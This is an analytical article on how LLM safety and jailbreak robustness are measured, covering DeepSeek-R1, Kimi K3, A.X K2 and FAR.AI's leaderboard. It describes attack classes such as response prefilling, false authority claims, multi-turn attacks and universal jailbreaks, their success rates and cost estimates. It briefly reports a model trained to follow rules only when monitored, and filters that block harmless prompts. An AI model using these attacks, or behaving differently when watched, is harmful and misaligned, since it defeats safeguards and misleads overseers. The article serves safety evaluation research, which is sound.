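If a judge flags 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a model that is never unsafe has a measured failure rate of 5%, and a model that is unsafe 10% of the time has a measured rate of 12.5%. The measured difference between the two models is 7.5 percentage points, but the true difference is 10.

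The values of s and f depend on how a model writes, so the tester cannot apply the same correction to every model. Blunt refusals are easier to label than partial help, which is why the Qwen team's two judges agreed almost perfectly about one version of Qwen3-4B and differed by 12 to 14 points on another.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested how well two judges could spot statements in Kimi K3's reasoning traces that it was taking part in a test. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Agarwal read 100 transcripts and found such a statement in every one. One judge found it in 93 and the other in 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to the software, which cut the transcripts to 6,000 characters before the judges read them. The judges differed by 20 points even though the task was easier than judging harm. Because all 100 transcripts contained such a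 statement, the test could not measure false alarms.

Some judges score responses on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. Under StrongREJECT's rubric, a refusal scores 0, and any other response scores between 0 and 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is. Agarwal reports an average of 0.048 for Kimi K3. A model could get that average by giving fully harmful responses to about 5% of requests or by scoring 0.25 on about 19%, and 0 on the rest in either case, but those two models would behave rather differently. Agarwal lists this result under jailbreak robustness, but StrongREJECT's 313 requests contain no jailbreaks unless the tester adds them.

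### DeepSeek-R1's average of 95

DeepSeek's own safety report on R1 illustrates several of these choices. The report, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives R1 an average score of 95.0 on six benchmarks, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek copied four of the six scores from the HELM Safety leaderboard in April 2025. These are the scores for XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests (blunt requests about severe harms), BBQ (questions that test for social bias) and Anthropic Red Team. The last has 995 prompts from conversations in which people attacked Anthropic's models, according to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*. HELM reuses them as a fixed list, so nobody adjusts an attack after seeing how R1 responds. DeepSeek ran the other two benchmarks itself, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer (requests that a model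 should decline).

The average safety score of 95.0 is for R1 combined with the external filter on DeepSeek's own service. The filter uses keywords to pick out conversations, which DeepSeek-V3 then checks against written safety standards. The service can then retract a response that breaks those standards.

The keyword list lowers the running cost because V3 reviews only part of the traffic, but V3 never reviews a harmful exchange if the user's message contains none of the listed words. The standards cover much more than misuse. They also prohibit swearing, predictions of earthquakes or stock-market crashes, and false promises to send an email or upgrade the user's service, so a retracted response was not necessarily dangerous.

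DeepSeek also reported results without the filter. The table's first column is the average of the five benchmarks other than HarmBench, calculated from DeepSeek's figures.

| Model | Other five | HarmBench | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 96.1 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 96.1 | 35.0 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter, trace hidden | 96.0 | 58.0 | 89.7 |
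| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 96.4 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| o1 | 95.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.8 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.8 | 83.0 | 95.3 |

Without the filter, R1 responded safely to about a third of HarmBench's prompts, yet its average across the six benchmarks was still 85.9. The other five benchmarks barely distinguish the models, and each counts as much as HarmBench. DeepSeek gives only one score for each of those five, so the entire drop from 95.0 with the filter to 85.9 without it comes from R1's 54.3-point loss on HarmBench, divided by six.

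An average can hide this kind of unevenness in any safety test. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A benchmark that weighted these two topics equally would give the same models an average of 60%, while one with nine misinformation prompts for every privacy or impersonation prompt would give them 89%.

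### Why R1 did badly on HarmBench

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright-related requests. When asked for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World", for example, R1 did not refuse, and the judge marked the response unsafe. Many people would worry less about a low score caused by such responses than about one caused by help with chemical weapons.

Copyright prompts can't account for most of the points R1 lost. They make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts. If DeepSeek used the standard set, failing all 100 would explain only 25 of the 65 points, so R1 must also have responded unsafely to at least 160 of the other 300 prompts.

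Part of the remainder comes from the reasoning traces. When the judge graded only the final answers, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, so on roughly a quarter of the prompts R1 wrote an objectionable trace but gave an acceptable answer. How much this matters depends on whether the user can see the traces. Even if R1 failed every copyright prompt, a score of 58.0 implies that at least 68 of its answers to the other 300 prompts were unsafe.

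DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's original judge, Llama-2-13B, with GPT-4o because it found the original's results unreliable. This was probably an improvement, since Llama-2-13B was small and fairly old by then. But DeepSeek published no scores from the original judge, so it's hard to say how much the change affected R1's score of 35.0, and that score is not comparable with HarmBench scores that other testers obtained in other ways. An earlier version of GPT-4o was also one of the models compared, and a judge may be lenient towards responses that resemble its own.

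Finally, DeepSeek counted as safe every response that the filter blocked. That is reasonable for measuring a service, because the user receives nothing harmful. Ubicloud, a cloud company that runs its own safety tests, instead leaves out any prompt that a provider blocks before the model sees it, and reports those prompts separately. A similar rule for R1 would remove at least the 54.3% of HarmBench prompts on which the filter turned a failure into a success. The remaining 45.7% includes the 35.0% that R1 handled safely without the filter, so its score would be at most about 77%. Depending on how it treated blocked responses, DeepSeek could have reported 89%, at most about 77%, or 35% from much the same responses.

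The 89.3 score is the relevant one for someone who uses DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek compares it with results for other companies' services, which also include any filters those companies apply. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it without adding a filter gets the model that scored 35.0.

### How much a refusal is worth

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, because public benchmarks differ in their topics, languages and judging. It divided unsafe content into 28 topics, wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o judged the responses using separate instructions for each topic. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on more than 95% of a sample.

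The judge used three labels. A *safe* response addresses the question, acknowledges the risk and offers suitable cautions. An *unsafe* response breaks the standards. A *rejection* merely declines, and DeepSeek ranks it between the other two because it gives the user no useful warning. The first two columns of the table come from DeepSeek. The last three show scores for the same results, with full credit for a safe response, none for an unsafe one, and a different amount in each column for a rejection.

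| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Score, no credit | Score, 80% credit | Score, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2 | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |

If rejections get full credit, filtered R1 ranks first and Claude third. If they get no credit, Claude leads by a wide margin, and the filter lowers R1's score because it removed some safe responses along with the unsafe ones. The unsafe share fell by 16.7 points, but the rejected share rose by 21.7 points, so about 5% of the questions lost a safe response.

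DeepSeek gave refusals 80% credit in a related test that translated the questions into 50 languages, so a model that refused every question would score 80. Unfiltered R1 scored 74.2, which DeepSeek described as a "moderate level of safety". Claude scored 88.3 and filtered R1 scored 85.9.

The filter also affects the findings on particular topics. DeepSeek says that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, but 6.6% of its responses on crime were unsafe with the filter and 28.9% without it, the highest of any model in the comparison. These figures are for direct questions. Adding jailbreaks to the questions more than tripled unfiltered R1's overall unsafe rate.

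Filters can distort tests of over-refusal just as badly. When Agarwal ran Kimi K3's published weights on another company's servers without a filter, the model refused 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Through Moonshot's own service, the refusal rate was about 70%. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, but Moonshot's service returned an empty response to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests that the filter caused the gap. Anyone who tested only the service would have concluded that Kimi K3 itself refuses most harmless prompts.

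### No failures in 300 prompts

As noted earlier, a model with no failures on 300 random prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The limit comes from a short calculation. If a model responds unsafely to a share p of all prompts of some kind, the chance that n randomly drawn prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

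(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 100 prompts, p is about 3%, and Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* gives that as the size of one of DeepSeek's six benchmarks. Claude and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 100.0 on it and R1 scored 97.5, a difference small enough to be chance. (Agarwal gives 3.6% as the upper limit after no failures in 100, because a two-sided interval puts 2.5% rather than 5% in the upper tail.)

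When the judge misses unsafe responses, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 prompts without a recorded failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.25%.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. DeepSeek's 1,120 questions are 560 questions, each in two languages, and a model that mishandles one in Chinese will often mishandle it in English. WildJailbreak's prompts reuse the same tactics in different combinations. This overlap makes the effective number of prompts smaller than the number listed, so the limit should be higher.

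More importantly, the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. If one researcher writes all 300 requests, the result is evidence of how the model would handle other requests that researcher might think of, but very little evidence of how it would handle a fraudster's. Adding prompts from the same source makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to what a fraudster would ask.

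Even a random sample can miss a rare weakness. Suppose a model always gives harmful help with one request in 200 and never with the others. Its failure rate is 0.5%, so 300 random prompts have a 22% chance of including no failures (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The model is very safe for ordinary users, but someone who finds the kind of request that fails can use it to get harmful help every time.

### Training for the test

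Developers often train and test on the same family of prompts, as the Qwen team did with WildJailbreak. The test prompts were different from the training prompts, so Qwen3-4B could not have just memorised its answers. But it could have learned to recognise WildJailbreak's style, and the test can't distinguish this from a general ability to recognise harmful requests.

Holding back some of the prompts doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same source as the rest. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had an AI agent restore refusals to a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed them. The agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen its final version. Both sets came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, so a good result on the hidden questions would rule out memorisation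 but wouldn't show that the refusals extended to other kinds of request.

A better check uses a different benchmark altogether. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents trained models to do better on safety benchmarks. Each agent worked on one of ten problems, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, and could repeatedly test its methods. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in long test conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training for a benchmark can therefore produce real improvements beyond it. This is good evidence for something like claim 2, that a model copes with new forms of request, though every problem in the study already had a public benchmark that captured it reasonably well.

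Some testers keep their prompts secret so that developers cannot train on the exact prompts. The security company Gray Swan, for example, publishes scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but withholds the test items. Outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of prompts and the judge it uses to score responses.

Who writes the test also matters. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes tests the company wrote for risks that had no public benchmark. The company measured NVIDIA's Nemotron on them, trained the model to do better and measured it again. Each test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar one it should complete, which guards against rewarding a model that refuses everything. But Scale AI created both the tests and the training, which it sells as a service, so a gain on someone else's test would be more convincing.

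### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that tries to deal with several of these problems. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it has five parts, four of them public evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA, from a Scale AI benchmark on national security and public safety;
- CyberSecEval-AA, on cybersecurity;
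- Iris Safety-AA;
- OR-Bench-AA, on over-refusal;
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives an example of the distinction FORTRESS is meant to test. As part of ordinary work, an analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reports on a chemical plant accident. The next request, presented as a training exercise, is for a way to cause such an accident.

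The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, R, with the compliance rate on harmless ones, C, and gives R more weight. If the combination is an ordinary weighted average, it has the form

S = wR + (1 − w)C, with w above 0.5.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the weight given to refusals, w. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. With w = 0.6, the second wins by 86 to 85. With w = 0.7, the first wins by 87.5 to 84.5. A model that refuses everything scores 100w, so a higher w also lowers the penalty for excessive caution. Artificial Analysis justifies the emphasis on refusals by the severity of the harms it covers.

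The company deliberately limited those harms to a few that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including child abuse, self-harm, offensive cyber work, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and political slant, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the judge's job easier and a good score easier to interpret. But *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* found that one of the omitted areas was among those where models did worst, and a developer that cared mainly about the index would have no reason to improve there.

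To reproduce what a motivated misuser would encounter, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces. By this standard, DeepSeek's headline safety score for R1 should have been 85.9, with 35.0 on HarmBench. This seems to me the right way to judge whether a model could be misused, but it makes training methods harder to compare. If a closed model scores higher than an open one, its developer may have trained better refusals or may just have a better filter.

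### Kimi K3 and offensive cyber work

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model offensive cyber tasks to carry out. This was a more direct test than counting how often it refused questions about hacking. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

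The testers mainly wanted to know how capable Kimi K3 was, and their results show some limit to the danger. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

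The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

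Most people would have expected more resistance from Kimi K3, given its benchmark scores. Agarwal's audit of the published weights found that the model refused 86.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and averaged 0.048 on StrongREJECT, close to GPT-4o's score. Those benchmarks consist of single messages, whereas the government tasks required the model to work as an agent over many steps. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is also ordinary work for security professionals, so refusing would not always be the right response. UK AISI and CAISI give no refusal rate to compare with the benchmark figures, but their result is more informative for someone worried about cyberattacks.

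A model's measured safety can also stay flat while its own conduct changes. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning made a specially prepared version of Kimi K2.6 much more likely to follow company rules only when monitored, although the reward did not favour this. The paper reported no significant drop in measured safety at any stage.

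## Robustness under attack

A safety score is an average over prompts chosen before the test, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. *Robustness* is a model's performance against the best attack that someone can find with a stated level of access and a stated budget of money, time and attempts. Access means what the attacker can see and change.

Let A be the set of attacks within that budget and access, and let ASR(a) be the attack success rate of attack a over a set of harmful requests. Then

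robustness = 1 − max ASR(a), over all attacks a in A.

A test with a fixed list of m jailbreaks typically reports something else:

1 − (1/m) Σᵢ ASR(aᵢ).

If nine of ten jailbreaks on the list never work and the tenth works on every request, the first formula gives zero and the second gives 90%. An attacker who has the tenth doesn't need the others. Researchers call an attack that works across a wide range of requests a *universal jailbreak*.

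An attacker can also use a different attack for each request. If two jailbreaks each work on a different half of the requests, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets help with every request.

Nobody can run every attack in A, so a test can show that a model is fragile but can't prove that it is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that a defence's developer can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

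Attackers can have one of three levels of access to a model. Some see only the text it writes, some also see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and some have the weights and can compute anything from them. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has the third level.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. In their view, a defence is not secure if a day of computation on a cluster of chips can break it. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether a method works at all. But for a model in use, a defence that stops an amateur and not an intelligence agency is still worth having, so the resources an attack requires matter too. A claim of robustness means very little unless it states what resources the attacker had.

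### Old jailbreaks, automated search and people

The easiest test to run uses existing jailbreaks. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a test that applies widely known public jailbreaks and reports a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable responses without the attacks minus the share with them. The test is easy to repeat and uses the same attacks on every model. However, the attacks don't adapt to the model's responses, and a developer can train against them.

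An automated search revises the attack based on the results. In one common form, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. This requires no access to the weights and produces ordinary conversation instead of gibberish, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of search, including one in which the attacker was a language model trained with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, and rewarded according to how well its attacks worked.

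Human attackers are slower and more expensive than automated search, but they're often more successful. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants attacked defended models. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset of scenarios and defences. The comparison somewhat favours the human attackers, because a scenario counts as broken if any participant broke it.

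The team tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist instructions planted in the material it reads, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of those from an automated search. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request.

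This evidence is indirect, because none of the 12 was a safety RL stage like R1's and many were designed for planted instructions instead of jailbreaks. But like a safety RL stage that includes jailbreaks among its prompts, the two training methods use attacks collected or generated beforehand and rely on the model to generalise to new ones.

### A 1% chance, 100 times

Suppose that each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

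1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

After 300 attempts it is about 95%, and software can make 300 attempts while the attacker has lunch.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of producing a failure. In practice, failures tend to cluster in certain requests, as they did in Arena's repeated runs. When attempts are independent, this variation always makes repetition less effective than the average chance suggests.

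Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests on which at least one of N attempts works is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The exponent α controls how quickly repetition pays off. When it is small, many requests have a chance close to zero and hold out for a long time.

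In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average chance of success per attempt is about 9%. If every request had that chance, 100 attempts at each would almost certainly succeed at least once on all the requests. Because the chance varies between requests, the formula gives at least one success on 73% of them after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000.

Which of two attacks is more successful can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. They also found that 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate at 1,000 to within 1.7 percentage points on average, so testers may not need to run all 1,000.

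Attempts are also not independent when the prompt is identical each time and the model always picks its most likely output, because every response will be the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking how many responses are distinct before reporting a success rate for repeated attempts.

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in the other direction by learning from each refusal, and the formula can then badly underestimate the danger.

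The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model refuses every time. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for reasons like this.

An expert who can recognise a good answer needs an attack to work only once, but a novice who can't would be better served by one that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts work. If each attempt independently works with probability p, all k work with probability pᵏ, so an attack that works 90% of the time would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

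### DeepSeek's 2,232 templates

DeepSeek tested R1 against a fixed set of 2,232 jailbreak templates it had collected, joining them at random to the questions in its own safety test, which covers topics from terrorism to marriage ethics. GPT-4o again labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, this time with instructions to look for the traps in jailbreaks. The table, from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives percentages of all responses.

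| Model or service | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, plain | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
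| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |

Unfiltered R1's unsafe rate rose by 60.7 percentage points, more than three times the rise for any other model in the table. It also refused less often than before, although DeepSeek says that refusals rose for every model tested. Refusals did rise for the other models, presumably because many of the templates looked suspicious.

With the external filter, R1's unsafe rate under attack was 4.3%, lower than for plain questions. DeepSeek doesn't explain the drop, but the templates may contain more of the words on the filter's keyword list, which would have led the system to review more of the conversations. The system answered 8.4% of questions safely and blocked or refused nearly all the rest. That is a good result if every question deserves a refusal. But DeepSeek did not test the templates with harmless questions, so it is unknown how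 often the filter would block an innocent user who writes in a similar style.

R1's 85.9% was measured on the model's weights alone and o1's 12.1% through OpenAI's service, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained its model about seven times better. DeepSeek presumes that o1's many refusals come from strict controls around the model. R1 with its filter is the closer match for o1, and it does better, with 4.3% against 12.1%. Outsiders can't run o1 without OpenAI's service, so there is no o1 figure to compare with unfiltered R1.

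The absence of a filter can't fully explain R1's result. DeepSeek-V3 without its filter gave unsafe responses 36.4% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is also open-weight, did so 29.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o. R1 had been through a safety RL stage and was still far easier to jailbreak than either DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek doesn't give results from before that stage, so the training may have helped a little or not at all.

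All of these figures are averages over templates, and some templates probably worked much more often than the average. Claude's 26.2% could mean that every template worked about a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of them nearly always worked. In the second case, someone who knew which ones worked would have a universal jailbreak. Nobody revised a template after a refusal either, so every model in the table is probably less robust than its score suggests.

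### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has since tested newer open-weight models with attacks chosen for their effectiveness. In its May 2026 test, by Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three classes of attack, and each succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain.

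| Class of attack | What the attacker must control | Time needed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak found on social media | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text placed at the start of the model's response | Both of these and the start of the response | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The most successful attack didn't need a system message, which contains standing instructions that developers normally write and ordinary users of a chat website can't change. The attack also took the least time, because someone had already published it for an earlier DeepSeek model and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

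An old list of jailbreaks would have exposed this weakness if it included that jailbreak. Fixed lists are useful because failure on a known attack is strong evidence that a model isn't robust, though success on a long list is weak evidence that it is.

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which limits the harm. The testers worked entirely through DeepSeek's official API, so they did not need to download or alter the weights, and any safeguards on that API failed to stop them. This is clear evidence against claim 3, that a model withstands attacks through a chat window or programming interface.

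Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, describing it as its most capable open-weight model of around three trillion parameters. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started the model's answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

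If each attempt at a request had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who only repeated the request would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. An attacker who can start the model's response with the right text usually needs only one attempt. Chat windows don't normally allow this, but anyone who runs the weights can do it.

Moonshot had also reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This protection differs from training the model to refuse, because a model that has stopped refusing is still limited by its abilities.

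### A.X K2 and the effect of thinking

Many attackers work towards what they want over a conversation instead of using a ready-made text. The South Korean company SK Telecom tested such attacks on A.X K2, an open-weight model with 688 billion parameters that can answer with a reasoning trace ("thinking" mode) or without one. Its training included a safety RL stage in which a judge rated responses along nine dimensions. The reward favoured safe, informative answers over bare refusals.

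The table gives attack success rates from SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The test consists of 224 Korean prompts that the company's annotators wrote or collected at an internal event where people tried to break the model's safeguards. About 78% are conversations that build up to a harmful goal over several exchanges. The median prompt has six messages and the longest has 78. GPT-5 judged the results.

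| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% | +21.8 |
| A.X K1 (its predecessor) | 59.4% | 65.2% | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% | −25.5 |

Thinking made A.X K2 much easier to attack and GLM-5.1 much harder. The changes for the other two models are small enough to be chance with 224 prompts. A.X K2 did worst on malicious use, where thinking raised attackers' success rate from 15.8% to 52.6%. SK Telecom suggests the effect depends on how a model's safe behaviour is divided between its trace and its final answer. In a separate test, *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* found that reasoning made one jailbreak less successful on most models, but not all.

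The A.X K2 results do not establish that reasoning models are inherently fragile, nor do the GLM-5.1 results establish that a longer trace is a defence. An attacker can choose the weaker mode of a model that offers both. Judged by its weaker mode, Qwen3.5 was the most robust of the four, with an attack success rate of 21.9%, followed by A.X K2 with 33.9%. SK Telecom's claim that A.X K2 is the most robust covers only non-thinking mode.

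The improvement over A.X K1 is large in both modes, and it is encouraging that it appears in long conversations. But A.X K2 differs from its predecessor in much more than its safety training, and that training also used attack prompts that may have resembled those in the test. The 224 test prompts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who could read A.X K2's refusals and revise the conversation would probably succeed more than 33.9% of the time.

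### Two services that held

FAR.AI's work also contains the best evidence that jailbreaks don't always succeed so easily. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July, ranks four closed models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers broke publicly known jailbreaks into building blocks and added a few of their own, for a total of 67 that can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones, all on requests about mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

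They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains.

| Service | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

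The cost estimate comes from the random search, in which about one combination in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5. An attacker who kept trying would soon find one, at an estimated cost of $24 in the cyber domain alone. For the two services where the search found no universal combination, Timm and colleagues calculated the least that finding one would probably cost, if one exists. Zero successes in 1,000 are still consistent with a true share as high as about 0.3%, by the same rule that applies to 300 prompts without a failure.

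All four models are closed, so keeping the weights private isn't enough. The attacks and conditions were the same, so the safeguards are the most likely reason for a gap of more than a hundredfold. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the strongest safeguards came from over a year of investment in layered defences. These combine refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors on the model's reasoning or internal activity.

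If three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But their mistakes are rarely independent, because a disguise that fools the model may well fool a filter trained on similar examples. An adaptive attacker will look for those cases. Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested, even in combination, with success rates above 90% for three and 71% for the fourth. They concluded that stacking filters does not solve the problem, though it stops some unsophisticated attackers.

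These findings don't necessarily conflict. Nasr and colleagues used attacks designed to defeat the filters, most of which were small classifiers. Timm and colleagues tested much stronger services with attacks that never changed in response to a refusal. They deliberately left out adaptive methods because those are often more complex and expensive, but plan to include them in later versions. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, also said that the ranking is not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

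Stronger attacks give reason for some caution about the $14,000 figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated search that got past two of the most difficult public safeguard systems, in one case using about $330 and 660,000 queries. The two costs aren't directly comparable, since the cheaper attack raised the average score on harmful questions to only about 25%. A provider that monitors its accounts might also detect that many queries.

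FAR.AI acknowledges other limits. It calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and says that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its own tools, not what one would sell for. Skilled attackers should do much better, as the expert-guided results show. An improvement in one domain may not carry over to others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains.

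The ranking's main limit for open reasoning models is that it is based on tests of whole services, including any filters. The results show that a developer can make a hosted model hard to break with common methods, but not that reinforcement learning alone would achieve this.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, measures the effort needed to break a model in expert time instead of dollars. His team broke every system it tested, but over six months the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, which Davies takes as a sign that the gains came from deliberate work on safeguards. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

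## Why trained refusals fail under attack

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct harmful request, but answered almost all of them when testers supplied the right opening words. Safety RL can leave a gap like this for several reasons, the simplest being that reinforcement learning corrects only the mistakes a model makes during training.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model gives harmful help on a training prompt once in 1,000 responses. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains at least one failure is

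1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

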